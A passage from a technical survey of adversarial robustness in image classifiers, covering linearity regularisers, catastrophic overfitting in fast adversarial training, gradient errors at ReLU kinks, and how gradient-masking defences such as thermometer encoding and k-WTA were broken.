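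|---|---|---|
| 1 | around 10 | 0.0% |
| 2 | around 10 | 0.0% |
| 4 | around 0.1 | 45.9% |
| 8 | around 0.1 | 46.0% |
| 16 | around 0.1 | 46.1% |

Robustness and linearity appear together here, somewhere between two and four steps. That doesn't show which produces the other, so researchers have also tried training networks to be linear directly.

### Penalties on slope and curvature

The simplest penalty adds a multiple of ‖∇ℓ(x)‖² to the loss, which discourages steep gradients at the training images. Used alone, it can still produce a network like the one with s = 0.1 and k = 4, which looks safe at the input but fails a short distance away. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues noted in 2018 that such penalties either had not produced much robustness on complex datasets or had not been tested thoroughly.

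Their own method, CURE (short for curvature regularization), penalises the change in the gradient:

‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖².

Here z is a vector of length 1 in the FGSM direction, and h sets how far away to take the second gradient. They started from ordinary trained networks and trained them for 20 more epochs with this penalty. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10, with attacks limited to 8/255.

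| Network and test | Ordinary training | CURE | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer network, clean images | 94.9% | 81.2% | 79.4% |
| 18-layer network, 20-step PGD | 0.0% | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| Wide network, clean images | 94.6% | 83.1% | 87.3% |
| Wide network, 20-step PGD | 0.0% | 41.4% | 45.8% |

Running PGD for 100 steps lowered the wide network's accuracy only slightly, to 41.1%, and an attack that doesn't use gradients lowered it less than PGD did. Qin and colleagues later trained their own version of CURE on a similar network. It kept 45.4% accuracy under their strongest attack, compared with 48.8% for adversarial training. The robustness seems genuine, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues took it as confirmation that adversarial training works by lowering curvature.

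### A penalty on linearity error

Qin and colleagues started from a simple inequality. For any perturbation δ within the budget,

|ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x)| ≤ |δ·∇ℓ(x)| + γ(ε, x).

The first term on the right is the change that the linear approximation predicts, and the second is the largest error in that prediction. An attacker can't raise the loss much if both are small. Their local linearity regularizer (LLR) therefore penalises both, and training minimises

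ℓ(x) + λγ(ε, x) + μ|δ*·∇ℓ(x)|,

where δ* is the perturbation with the largest linearity error, and λ and μ set the weights of the two penalties. Finding δ* takes an inner search, much as adversarial training does, but a short search is often enough.

On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with a budget of 4/255, LLR training with two search steps reached 47.0% accuracy under attack, compared with 39.7% for adversarial training with 30 steps. LLR training took 7 hours and adversarial training took 36 on the same number of chips. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, the best LLR network reached 52.8%, compared with 49.8% for adversarial training on the same architecture. These were leading results in 2019. LLR lost its advantage on ImageNet at 16/255, where both methods had about 6% accuracy under attack and LLR was less accurate on clean images.

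They also tried the linearity term without the slope term. Accuracy under attack fell from 51.1% to 49.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 47.0% to 41.3% on ImageNet, so most of the robustness remained. A perfectly linear classifier can be fragile, so linearity alone cannot explain this robustness, and something else must be limiting the slope.

This is because γ measures how linear the loss is, not how linear the margin is. With two classes, the usual loss is ln(1 + e^(−M)), where M is the margin. Suppose the margin is 3 and an attack lowers it linearly by 4. The loss rises from 0.05 to 1.31, but extrapolating from its gradient at the input gives only 0.24, so the linearity error is 1.07. If the margin is also 3 but a tenth as steep, the same attack lowers it by 0.4 and the linearity error is 0.004. The margin is linear in both cases, yet the errors differ by a factor of more than 250.

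Penalising γ therefore penalises steep margins too. Qin and colleagues proved a general version of this for common losses. Up to the error of a quadratic approximation, a small γ forces |δ·∇ℓ(x)| to be small as well. Penalising γ also closely resembles adversarial training. When a network is confident about an image, the loss and its gradient there are both close to zero, so γ nearly equals the highest loss within the budget. CURE has a similar ambiguity, because the loss of an exactly linear classifier is curved, and steeper classifiers have more curved losses.

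### Catastrophic overfitting

One-step attacks would make adversarial training much faster. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) showed that they can work and described how they can fail. With a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a network trained on FGSM examples classified 85.18% of clean images correctly but had 0.00% accuracy under 50-step PGD. Starting each FGSM step from a random point within the budget raised accuracy under PGD to 44.01%, and making the step 10/255 raised it to 46.06%. With other speed-ups, they trained a network to 45% accuracy under PGD in six minutes. The original PGD training method had taken about 80 hours on the same hardware.

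The networks in the failed runs had been robust earlier in training. Their accuracy under PGD then dropped to zero within an epoch or two, even on the training images, while their accuracy under FGSM rose. Wong and colleagues called this catastrophic overfitting.

1. Early in training, the gradient changes little within the budget, so FGSM finds nearly the worst perturbation and training on it makes the network robust.
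2. The optimiser only ever lowers the loss at the point that FGSM reaches. It can do so by lowering the loss throughout the surrounding region, or by bending the function so that the gradient at the input leads to a harmless point.
3. Once the function bends like this, FGSM examples are easy to classify. A many-step attack recomputes the gradient on the way and finds errors that FGSM skips.
4. The training attack no longer produces damaging examples, so the loss gives almost no signal that anything is wrong.

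Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, showed the bend by testing a collapsed network with FGSM steps of different sizes. The network had trained on steps of 8/255. Its accuracy was high for steps of 6/255 but dropped sharply for steps of 2/255. The smaller step did more damage than the larger one in the same direction, which can't happen if the margin falls in a straight line.

Accuracy on FGSM examples can exceed accuracy on clean images. One reason may be that the attack uses the correct label to compute the perturbation, so the perturbation can carry information about that label. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) likens the perturbation to a backdoor trigger, a pattern that a network has learned to associate with a particular output.

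### Measuring gradient alignment

Wong and colleagues suggested that random starts help by making the training examples more varied. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tested this by making the examples less varied. They trained on ten-step PGD examples but forced every pixel to change by exactly +ε or −ε, as FGSM does. Accuracy under attack was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for normal PGD training, so variety wasn't the important factor.

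They pointed out instead that a random start makes the perturbation shorter on average, because some pixels change by less than the maximum allowed. The step recommended by Wong and colleagues produces perturbations about as long as those from a plain FGSM step of 7/255. That plain step gave 45.35% accuracy under attack, against 45.60% with a random start, when both runs were stopped before any collapse. The linear approximation is more accurate over a shorter distance, which would explain the benefit. Random starts also stopped working at larger budgets, with accuracy falling to 0% at 10/255.

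Andriushchenko and Flammarion then tracked gradient alignment, the average cosine between the loss gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within the perturbation budget of that image. In one run, the collapse happened around epoch 23.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under FGSM | 43.5% | 86.7% |
| Accuracy under PGD | 40.1% | 0.0% |
| Gradient alignment | 0.95 | 0.05 |

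Until then, PGD had never raised the average loss more than 5% above the level FGSM reached. At that point, the gradient at the image became almost unrelated to gradients elsewhere within the perturbation budget.

The same thing happened to a network with a single convolutional layer and four filters, so depth isn't necessary. One filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplified small noise, so tiny changes to the image switched many ReLU units on or off. Setting that filter to zero raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks, the researchers couldn't trace the collapse to particular filters.

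Their remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty of 1 minus this cosine to FGSM training. They compared it with other methods on CIFAR-10, using 50-step PGD with ten restarts.

| Training method | Accuracy, budget 8/255 | Accuracy, budget 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.02% | 0.00% |
| FGSM, random start | 45.10% | 0.00% |
| FGSM + gradient-size penalty | 46.69% | 13.64% |
| FGSM + CURE penalty | 47.25% | 25.38% |
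| FGSM + GradAlign | 47.58% | 28.88% |
| 2-step PGD | 48.43% | 9.92% |
| 2-step PGD + GradAlign | 47.76% | 29.80% |
| 10-step PGD | 50.04% | 33.24% |

All three penalties prevented the collapse at 8/255. At 16/255, results varied widely between runs with the gradient-size penalty but were stable with the other two. GradAlign makes FGSM training about three times slower. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) instead adds a linearity-error penalty, like the one in LLR, to one-step training.

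### Watching the collapse batch by batch

More recently, Teymourian and colleagues compared the gradient at the start of the attack with the gradient at the perturbed image. Training already produces both gradients, so comparing them takes almost no extra computation. In one run, the alignment between them began to fall at batch 3,775, while accuracy under FGSM and PGD visibly separated only around batch 3,825. Their training method, SORA, tracks the ratio of the slope along the attack direction at the end of the step to the slope at the start. It takes larger steps when this ratio is close to 1 and smaller ones when it falls. They report that this consistently prevents the collapse with the same settings on every dataset.

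*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) identifies another early sign. A few training examples become "abnormal", meaning that the attack lowers their loss instead of raising it. With a plain FGSM step, this can happen only if the slope of the loss along the attack direction changes sign during the step, so the linear approximation has failed in that direction. Penalising these examples also prevents the collapse.

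In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) saved an FGSM-trained network every 100 batches. Between two consecutive checkpoints, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on clean images rose from 73% to 80%. More frequent measurements showed that the cosine similarity between the training attack and a PGD attack had fallen from 0.79 to 0.32 over the preceding 200 to 300 batches. Images with small margins tended to fail first.

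Pan also kept a running average of the weights, which stayed robust throughout. Moving in a straight line from the average to the collapsed weights changed the training loss by at most 7.5%, but removed 69–77% of the robustness. Pan describes the collapse as a drift that barely affects the training loss. This is compatible with the linearity explanation, because Pan computed that loss with the same one-step attack that had stopped working. The worst-case loss over the whole budget rose sharply along the same line.

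Pan's remedy resets the weights to their running average when robustness on held-out images drops by more than 8 percentage points. It needs a training method whose averaged weights stay robust, and it doesn't work for plain FGSM training. The table compares methods on 18-layer networks with perturbations of up to 8/255, under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks.

| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
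|---|---|---|
| GradAlign | 47.99% | 25.37% |
| Pan's method | 50.45% | 27.15% |
| PGD | 44.33% | 21.44% |
| PGD with averaged weights | 50.49% | 26.90% |

At this network size, one-step training now matches many-step training with about half the computation. In 2020, the one-step method GradAlign still trailed ten-step PGD by 2.5 points on CIFAR-10.

Another explanation of the collapse comes from *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025), which finds that a collapsing network almost completely loses features that several classes share. This could well happen alongside the bending of the loss, since it concerns which features the network stops using rather than why FGSM stops working.

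### Cause and effect

Robust training lowers curvature and linearity error, but part of that drop comes from scaling alone. Dividing a function by ten cuts its slope, curvature and linearity error tenfold. The cosine between gradients isn't affected by scaling, and it doesn't always rise with robustness. In Durgule's experiment from the previous section, the more robust of the two adversarially trained networks had the less stable gradient.

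The evidence that linearity produces robustness comes mainly from CURE and LLR, but both penalise steep margins as well as curved ones. GradAlign separates steepness from curvature better because it uses the cosine between gradients, which doesn't depend on their length. With two classes, the gradients of the loss and the margin also lie along the same line, so the loss function's own curvature doesn't affect the cosine. A steep linear classifier would have perfect gradient alignment and still be easy to fool, so alignment can't be sufficient for robustness.

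GradAlign's results suggest that it mainly keeps the training attack accurate. With two-step PGD training, it raised accuracy from 9.92% to 29.80% at 16/255, where training often collapsed, but gave no improvement at 8/255, where it didn't. FGSM training on ImageNet at 4/255 didn't collapse either, and accuracy under attack was 30.6% without GradAlign and 30.5% with it. If linearity made networks robust independently of the attack, we would expect GradAlign to help even where training didn't collapse.

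The early fall in alignment supports the same interpretation. The gradient becomes a poor guide for the attack, the attack weakens, and then robustness disappears. The timing alone can't rule out a common cause, but penalties that preserve alignment also prevent the collapse, which makes it much more likely that losing alignment helps cause it.

Pan's method achieves its robustness with two additional loss terms, which penalise differences between the scores for a clean image and its attacked version. These terms don't penalise nonlinearity itself, because a curved function can keep the differences as small as a linear one can if its scores barely change within the perturbation budget.

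## When the network has no derivative at the input

The linear explanation starts from the gradient at the input, but a ReLU network has no gradient on a kink. An input on a kink can have adversarial examples very close to it, but it can also be completely safe even though the margin changes steeply in every direction.

### One slope for each direction

The absolute value |x| has no derivative at zero. A small step t to the right raises it by t, and so does an equal step to the left. A linear function that rises in one direction must fall by the same amount in the opposite direction, so no linear function matches |x| on both sides. ReLU has the same problem because it rises to the right of zero and stays constant to the left.

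Each side still has its own slope. The directional derivative of f at x along v is the rate at which f changes as you leave x in that direction. Kakade and Lee (2018), in *Provably Correct Automatic Subdifferentiation for Qualified Programs*, write it as

D[f; v](x) = the limit of (f(x + tv) − f(x)) / t as t falls to 0.

Where the gradient g exists, the directional derivative along v is g·v, so reversing v reverses its sign. At a kink, this need not happen. At zero, the directional derivative of ReLU is 1 to the right and 0 to the left, and that of |x| is 1 in both directions.

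The margin of a ReLU network is exactly linear for some distance along any straight line leaving an input, even if the input is on a kink. The linear argument therefore still holds if we replace the gradient with the directional derivative along the attack, as long as that slope continues far enough.

Finding the worst direction is harder, though. FGSM chooses the change to each coordinate separately, which relies on the slopes along the coordinates adding together. In the two-unit network from the first section, both units are at their kinks at (0.5, 0.5), where the margin is 0.5. Raising x₁ alone lowers the margin at a rate of 1, and raising x₂ alone lowers it at a rate of 2. Raising both equally lowers it at a rate of 4 rather than their sum, 3, so the margin reaches zero once each has risen by 0.125.

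The Clarke subdifferential describes a kink using the gradients around it. At a point x, it contains every limit of the gradients at differentiable points approaching x, along with all weighted averages of those limits. For ReLU at zero, the nearby gradients are 0 and 1, so the set is the interval from 0 to 1. For |x| at zero, it is the interval from −1 to 1. At (0.5, 0.5) in the two-unit network, four linear regions meet, and the set is a parallelogram whose corners are their gradients. Where the gradient exists and is continuous, the set contains only that gradient.

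### A peak and a valley

Take an input with 784 coordinates, as many as an MNIST digit, all equal to zero. Compare two possible margins:

- peak: 0.5 − (|x₁| + |x₂| + … + |x₇₈₄|)
- valley: 0.5 + (|x₁| + |x₂| + … + |x₇₈₄|)

A ReLU network can compute either, because |x| equals ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

Software usually treats the derivative of ReLU at zero as zero, so it returns a gradient of zero for both margins, and FGSM leaves the input unchanged. But at the peak, changing every coordinate by 0.001, up or down, lowers the margin from 0.5 to −0.284, and the model misclassifies the input. In the valley, the same change raises the margin to 1.284, and no change can cause an error.

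The Clarke subdifferential is the same set at the peak and the valley, consisting of every vector whose coordinates lie between −1 and 1. The directional derivatives differ. If every coordinate moves at rate 1, the margin falls at a rate of 784 from the peak and rises at the same rate from the valley.

The Clarke subdifferential can still prove that an input is safe. *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (Zhou, Shaikh and colleagues, 2022) uses it to bound the steepest rate at which a network's output can change within a region. For an L∞ budget, each vector in the subdifferential is measured by its L1 norm, which is at most 784 here. Changes smaller than 0.5/784, or 0.00064, per coordinate therefore cannot reduce the margin to zero. Errors around the peak begin at exactly that size, but the bound is far too conservative for the valley. Computing the steepest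 rate exactly is NP-hard for ReLU networks, and Zhou and colleagues point out that methods with full guarantees don't scale to large networks.

PGD with a random start finds the errors around the peak. If each coordinate starts at a random value between −0.001 and 0.001, the margin is about 0.108 and the gradient almost certainly exists. PGD then uses the gradient to move every coordinate further from zero until the margin reaches −0.284.

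At the peak, random noise works as well as a deliberate attack. Any pattern of +0.001 and −0.001 lowers the margin by 0.784, since the contributions never cancel. On real networks, noise does far less damage than an attack of the same size, as Szegedy and colleagues found in 2013 and Sutton and colleagues found in 2023. Peaks this steep in every direction therefore can't be the usual source of adversarial examples.

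### Wrong gradients where the derivative exists

Backpropagation can also return the wrong derivative when the function has no kink. The function f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x, so its derivative is 1 everywhere, but Kakade and Lee found that TensorFlow and PyTorch, two widely used machine-learning libraries, both returned 0 at x = 0. The function 10x − 9f(x) also equals x, but the libraries returned 10 at x = 0.

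This happens because backpropagation combines the slopes of individual operations. At zero, both ReLU units are at their kinks, and each contributes a slope of 0. The kinks cancel in the function itself because one unit switches on exactly where the other switches off, but backpropagation doesn't account for this.

Choosing another slope for ReLU at zero doesn't solve the problem in general. A slope of ½ gives the right answer in both examples. But ReLU(ReLU(x)) − ReLU(−x) also equals x, and if the slope at zero is s, backpropagation returns s² + s. For s between 0 and 1, this equals the correct derivative, 1, only when s is (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618.

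FGSM can miss adversarial examples even in an exactly linear classifier if the network is built from ReLUs that have no derivative at the input. Suppose the margin is 0.5 − (x₁ + … + x₇₈₄), but the network computes each xᵢ as ReLU(xᵢ) − ReLU(−xᵢ). Both premises of the linear explanation hold, and raising every coordinate from 0 to 0.001 changes the label. But FGSM fails at the origin, because the software sets the derivative of ReLU at 0 to 0 and therefore returns a gradient of zero.

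Kakade and Lee designed a method that avoids such errors, provided the program's basic operations meet certain conditions. It picks a random direction and differentiates the branch that the program would take if x moved slightly in that direction. In the first example, the method returns 1 whether the direction is left or right. With probability 1, it returns a member of the Clarke subdifferential, and it takes at most about six times as long as evaluating the function. At the peak, it would return a vector of +1s and −1s, which FGSM could use.

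### When backpropagation is provably correct

Bolte and Pauwels (2020), in *A mathematical model for automatic differentiation in machine learning*, developed a theory of what backpropagation computes for functions with kinks. They showed that, for a class that includes most functions in machine learning, backpropagation returns the true gradient everywhere except on a set of zero volume. Lee, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *On Correctness of Automatic Differentiation for Non-Differentiable Functions*, reached the same conclusion for another broad class.

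The exceptions include artificial critical points, where backpropagation returns zero, as if the function were flat, although zero isn't in the Clarke subdifferential. The origin is such a point for ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). Bolte and Pauwels, who named these points, proved that stochastic gradient descent from random initial weights doesn't lead to them. Their result doesn't cover an attack that starts at a particular image, which is another reason to give PGD a random start.

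Zero volume is a weak guarantee on a computer, which can represent only finitely many numbers. Those numbers have zero volume, so backpropagation could be wrong at all of them without contradicting the theorem. Lee, Park and Aiken (2023), in *On the Correctness of Automatic Differentiation for Neural Networks with Machine-Representable Parameters*, constructed a program that computes a straight line of slope 1, but backpropagation through it returns an arbitrary wrong slope at every number the machine can represent.

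They also proved that if every unit in an ordinary network has its own bias, a constant added to the unit's input, backpropagation returns the correct derivative with respect to the weights and biases wherever that derivative exists. Elsewhere, it returns a member of the Clarke subdifferential, as long as the slope of ReLU at zero is set to 0 or 1. The derivative is correct where it exists because changing a unit's bias can move that unit off its kink in either direction, so the network's output can be differentiable there only if its slope with respect to that unit's output is zero. Backpropagation then multiplies the arbitrary slope at the kink by zero.

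For a network with a million ReLU units and 32-bit weights, the derivative fails to exist for at most about 0.02% of all possible settings of the weights. With 16-bit weights, the bound exceeds 100%, so it gives no information.

These results concern training, in which the image stays fixed and the weights change. An attacker changes the image and keeps the weights fixed, and the guarantee doesn't carry over. Consider ReLU(x + b₁) − ReLU(−x + b₂) at x = b₁ = b₂ = 0. The function has no derivative with respect to the biases there, so the theorem guarantees only that backpropagation returns a member of the Clarke subdifferential. With the biases fixed at zero, the derivative with respect to x is 1, but backpropagation returns 0.

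A simpler check does work for attackers. If no ReLU unit receives exactly zero and no other operation is at a kink, every step of the computation is differentiable. By the chain rule, backpropagation then gives the correct gradient for the pixels as well as the weights, apart from rounding error.

### Do real inputs land on kinks?

The standard reply to worries about kinks is Rademacher's theorem, which states that a locally Lipschitz function is differentiable almost everywhere. A function is locally Lipschitz if, near each point, its output changes by at most some fixed multiple of the distance moved. ReLU networks meet this condition, but step functions don't, because they jump. The two-unit network is non-differentiable only on two lines in the plane, and a point drawn from any distribution with a density misses both lines with probability 1.

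An 8-bit pixel has only 256 possible values, so images don't come from a continuous distribution. Much of an MNIST digit is exactly black. If black is stored as 0, a convolutional filter over a black patch outputs only its bias. If the bias is also zero, the unit is exactly at its kink on every black patch. Networks often start training with zero biases, and some layers never have any. This problem is easy to avoid, because training normally moves a bias away from zero, and rescaling the pixels can make black a non-zero value.

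Ties in max pooling are harder to avoid. Max pooling keeps the largest of several neighbouring values, typically four, and has a kink wherever two or more of them tie for largest. Over a patch of uniform colour, a filter gives the same output at all four positions, whatever its bias. If the four values were negative and a ReLU has set them to zero, the tie is harmless, because small changes leave them at zero. If the values are positive, an attacker can raise the result by raising any one of them, but must lower all four to lower it.

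No single gradient can describe how the maximum of (1, 1, 1, 1) responds to every small change in the values. *On the numerical reliability of nonsmooth autodiff* (Boustany, 2024) describes two rules for choosing a gradient here. Standard libraries choose the first of the tied values and return (1, 0, 0, 0). The alternative averages over the ties and returns (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25). Both results belong to the Clarke subdifferential. Under the first rule, lowering only the first value appears to lower the maximum, but it has no effect.

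Boustany compared the weight gradients from these two rules on VGG11, an 11-layer image network, using 1,000 random weight settings and the CIFAR-10 images. He counted a mini-batch, the images in one training step, as affected if the two gradients differed by more than a threshold meant to exclude ordinary rounding errors.

| Numerical precision | Mini-batches affected |
|---|---|
| 16 bits | 100% |
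| 32 bits | 46.67% |
| 64 bits | 0% |

One image can affect a whole batch, so the 32-bit figure doesn't mean that nearly half of the images cause a problem. If the batches contained 128 images, as in Boustany's training runs, and images were affected independently, the figure would correspond to about 0.5% of images. The absence of differences at 64 bits suggests that those at 32 bits came from limited precision, which can round two nearly equal values to the same number.

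Weight gradients also don't reveal the ties that matter most to an attacker. When four patches are identical, changing a filter's weights changes all four outputs equally, so both rules give the same weight gradient. But they give different pixel gradients, because the choice of winner determines which pixels receive the gradient. Boustany's percentages therefore don't measure how often uniform patches put an image on a kink.

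### Kinks that training places on the data

Training itself can put inputs on kinks. In the fragile network Vardi and colleagues analysed, each training example lies exactly on the kinks of the units that belong to the other examples.

*Minimal-Norm Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Classification* (Drabik, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) shows where the kinks lie in networks with one input and one hidden layer, when the weights are the smallest that give every training example a margin of at least 1. If the label changes at least three times along the line, and the inputs meet a mild condition on their positions, every kink falls within a run of neighbouring training inputs that share a label. The first and last runs contain no kinks.

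When a run has only one input, the kink must lie exactly on that input. One of their datasets has inputs at −2, −1, 1 and 2 with alternating labels, so the kinks are at −1 and 1. At the training example at −1, the margin peaks at 1 and falls at a rate of 2 to the left and 1 to the right. In longer runs, the kinks can fall between inputs, but they always bend the margin downwards. Extrapolating the slope from one side of such a kink overestimates the margin on the other side, so the linear approximation makes the network look safer than it is.

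These are exact optimal solutions for one-dimensional data. Practical training stops before reaching such an optimum, so the kinks may end up near the training inputs rather than exactly on them.

### The slope of ReLU at zero

Bertoin, Bolte and colleagues (2021), in *Numerical influence of ReLU'(0) on backpropagation*, studied whether the slope that software assigns to ReLU at zero affects training. They ran backpropagation with a slope of 0 and again with a slope of 1, on the same weights and data. With 32-bit numbers, the two gradients differed on at least one mini-batch for 40% of random weight settings. They differed for every setting with 16-bit numbers and for none with 64-bit numbers.

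The 32-bit figure is far higher than one would expect from the 0.02% bound for a million units. Lee and colleagues explain that their theorems assume exact arithmetic, whereas rounding can turn a tiny number into an exact zero. The two figures also measure different things, since a weight setting counts towards the 40% if even one batch in the dataset is affected.

Bertoin and colleagues reported that the choice of slope had a significant effect on learning, with 0 working best under plain stochastic gradient descent. According to Boustany, their 2023 erratum says the effect is considerably weaker than they first stated. In Boustany's own experiments with max pooling, realistic choices of derivative at a tie had no visible effect on training loss or test accuracy. Training averages over many images and steps, so an occasional wrong gradient does little harm. A single-step attack on one image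 has no such averaging, so a zero gradient at that image is enough to stop it.

### Close to a kink

ReLU inputs are often close to zero but rarely exactly zero. In one training run, Bertoin and colleagues recorded the ReLU input closest to zero in each mini-batch. Its absolute value was typically between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁶, and the first exact zero appeared at iteration 65.

A simple estimate gives similar numbers. If a million units receive independent, normally distributed inputs of typical size 1, the input closest to zero will be about a millionth away from it. In the random networks described earlier, an attack on a large photograph moves each first-layer unit's input by about 0.0026, thousands of times further. So the attack crosses the first kink almost immediately, even though the derivative exists at the image itself.

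The table shows how much this can matter for the peak and the valley. It compares a single FGSM step, with a budget of 0.001, from the origin and from a point where every coordinate is 0.0001.

| Margin | Each coordinate | Software's slope per coordinate | Predicted margin after FGSM | Actual margin after FGSM | Lowest margin within budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak | 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | −0.284 |
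| Peak | 0.0001 | −1 | −0.362 | −0.362 | −0.362 |
| Valley | 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Valley | 0.0001 | +1 | −0.206 | 1.206 | 0.500 |

Moving the input slightly off the kink makes the attack at the peak work, because the software now returns a useful gradient. Near the bottom of the valley, the gradient is also correct, but the prediction based on it is badly wrong. The slope changes sign after a step of 0.0001, a tenth of the budget, so FGSM overshoots the bottom and ends with a larger margin than it started with.

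If an input lies exactly on a kink, an attacker can usually move off it by adding a tiny random change and computing the gradient again, because almost every nearby point has a derivative by Rademacher's theorem. This doesn't help with a kink between the input and the edge of the perturbation budget, where the gradient at the input is already correct but stops applying too soon. The important quantity is then the total change in slope along the attack path. In wide random networks, the changes in slope at individual kinks largely cancel, but counting the kinks on the path can't show whether they also cancel in a trained network.

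## Models whose gradients are useless or missing

At a kink, a model's output is still continuous, and a tiny random step usually restores a useful gradient. Other models have outputs that jump, or that stay constant almost everywhere. These models help show whether a steep gradient causes adversarial examples or only helps people find them, which is hard to tell in an ordinary network.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, give the simple example of an undefended network whose scores are rounded extremely finely. Rounding makes every derivative zero or undefined, but it changes almost no labels, so almost every adversarial example still works. The derivative at the input therefore can't be what makes the rounded network vulnerable. However, the scores still follow the original slope over distances much longer than a rounding step,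 and an attacker can measure that slope by comparing the scores at two inputs that far apart.

### Four ways a gradient can fail

Gradient masking occurs when a model's gradient gives an attacker no useful direction, even though adversarial examples still exist near the input. The gradient can fail in several ways, and each has its own remedy.

| Gradient | Typical cause | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
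| Zero | Rounding or saturation | Compare outputs over a longer distance, or rescale the scores |
| Undefined | A jump in the output | Use a smooth stand-in for the step that jumps |
| Random | Noise added inside the model | Average the gradient over many runs |
| Defined but misleading | A bend or jump just beyond the input | Average over a neighbourhood, or start elsewhere |

Saturation can happen even in a linear classifier, because the two-class loss gradient contains the factor 1/(1 + e^M), which shrinks as the margin M grows. At a margin of 110, this factor is about 10⁻⁴⁸, which is too small for a 32-bit floating-point number, so the software returns zero. Dividing both class scores by 100 raises the factor to 0.25 without changing any predicted labels.

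Misleading gradients can also arise by accident during training, as in catastrophic overfitting.

### The 2018 review of defences

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had just accepted. Their designers claimed robustness against an attacker who knows the model and its weights, but had not proved it. Seven of the nine defences relied on masked gradients. New attacks defeated six of these completely and the other partially. The remaining two defences used adversarial training, and their original claims held up.

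Thermometer encoding, one of the failed defences, was based on the linear explanation. Its designers tried to break the network's linearity by replacing each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A small change to the pixel usually leaves the row unchanged, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere. Under the designers' own attack, the network kept 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.031, or about 8/255. Athalye and colleagues reduced its accuracy to 0% with the same budget, and to 1% with half that budget.

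They did this by running the real model forwards and changing only the backward pass, in which the software computes derivatives. They replaced the derivative of the encoding with that of a similar function made of ramps instead of steps. For defences that return a cleaned-up image close to the original, they used the identity function, which leaves its input unchanged. Using the replacement function on the forward pass too worked much less well or not at all, probably because the later layers then received values that would never occur in the real model.

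A stand-in can give a useful direction even when the true derivative is zero. Suppose a model rounds each of 784 pixel values to the nearest 0.1, multiplies each by a weight of +1 or −1, and adds up the results. An attacker moves every pixel by 0.03 in the harmful direction. If the pixel values are evenly spread, about 30% of them cross a rounding threshold, and their rounded values each change by 0.1. The average change is 0.03 per pixel, the same as without rounding. The total change is about 23.5, give or take 1.3, because the differences between pixels mostly cancel. The identity function therefore has the right slope for a step of this length.

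Defences that relied on randomness failed for a similar reason. One resized each image by a random amount and padded its borders. The model kept 32.8% accuracy against the designers' strongest attack, and they dismissed averaging over many more random choices as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over random choices and reduced accuracy to 0%.

They also listed warning signs of masking. One-step attacks may beat many-step attacks, attacks without gradients may beat attacks with them, or random search may find errors that gradient attacks miss. These signs are not conclusive. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (Rajhans and Khawarev, 2026) found that FGSM did more damage than PGD to a small network that detects phishing links. But the PGD attack took ten steps of 0.01, so it could move each feature by at most 0.1, while FGSM moved features by up to 0.3. Rajhans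 and Khawarev traced the difference in damage to the step size.

### A network designed to jump

In *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019) tried to destroy the gradient instead of hiding it. They replaced ReLU with k-winners-take-all (k-WTA), which keeps the k largest values in a layer and sets the rest to zero. A k-WTA unit can switch off while its value is still large, which makes the network's output jump, whereas a ReLU unit's output shrinks to zero before the unit switches off.

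Suppose a layer has two units with values 3.00 and 2.99, and it keeps the larger value and sets the other to zero. The next layer multiplies the first by +1 and the second by −1 and adds the results, so its output is 3.00. If a tiny change to the input lowers the first value to 2.98, the layer keeps the second value instead, and the output becomes −2.99.

Xiao and colleagues proved that in a wide enough layer with random weights, even a small change in the input's direction almost certainly changes which units win. They argue that training still works because different training images activate largely separate sets of units, so each update to the weights causes few jumps.

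The table gives the accuracy of 18-layer networks on CIFAR-10, with attacks limited to a perturbation budget of about 8/255. The k-WTA networks keep a tenth of the values in each layer. The first two columns come from Xiao and colleagues' tests, and the last comes from a later attack by Tramèr and colleagues.

| Training | ReLU | k-WTA, original tests | k-WTA, later attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 13.1% | 0% |
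| Adversarial | 43.6% | 50.7% | 0.16% |

Xiao and colleagues had checked for masking by attacking the k-WTA network with adversarial examples made on other networks. These transfer attacks did less damage than attacks that used the k-WTA network's own gradients, and they took this as a sign that the gradients were not masked. But *Beware the Black-Box*, a 2020 study of recent defences, describes the transfer attack they used as weak and not adapted to the defence. Tramèr and colleagues add that transfer attacks often fail unless the other network is nearly a copy of the target.

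Tramèr and colleagues first ran a 400-step PGD attack. The loss fluctuated wildly, and the attack seemed to find errors only by chance. They then traced the margin of one image along a random direction. The margin stayed roughly constant, jumped to a new level and levelled off again, all within a 0.1% change to the input. The gradient was correct on each plateau but gave no useful information about the margin beyond it.

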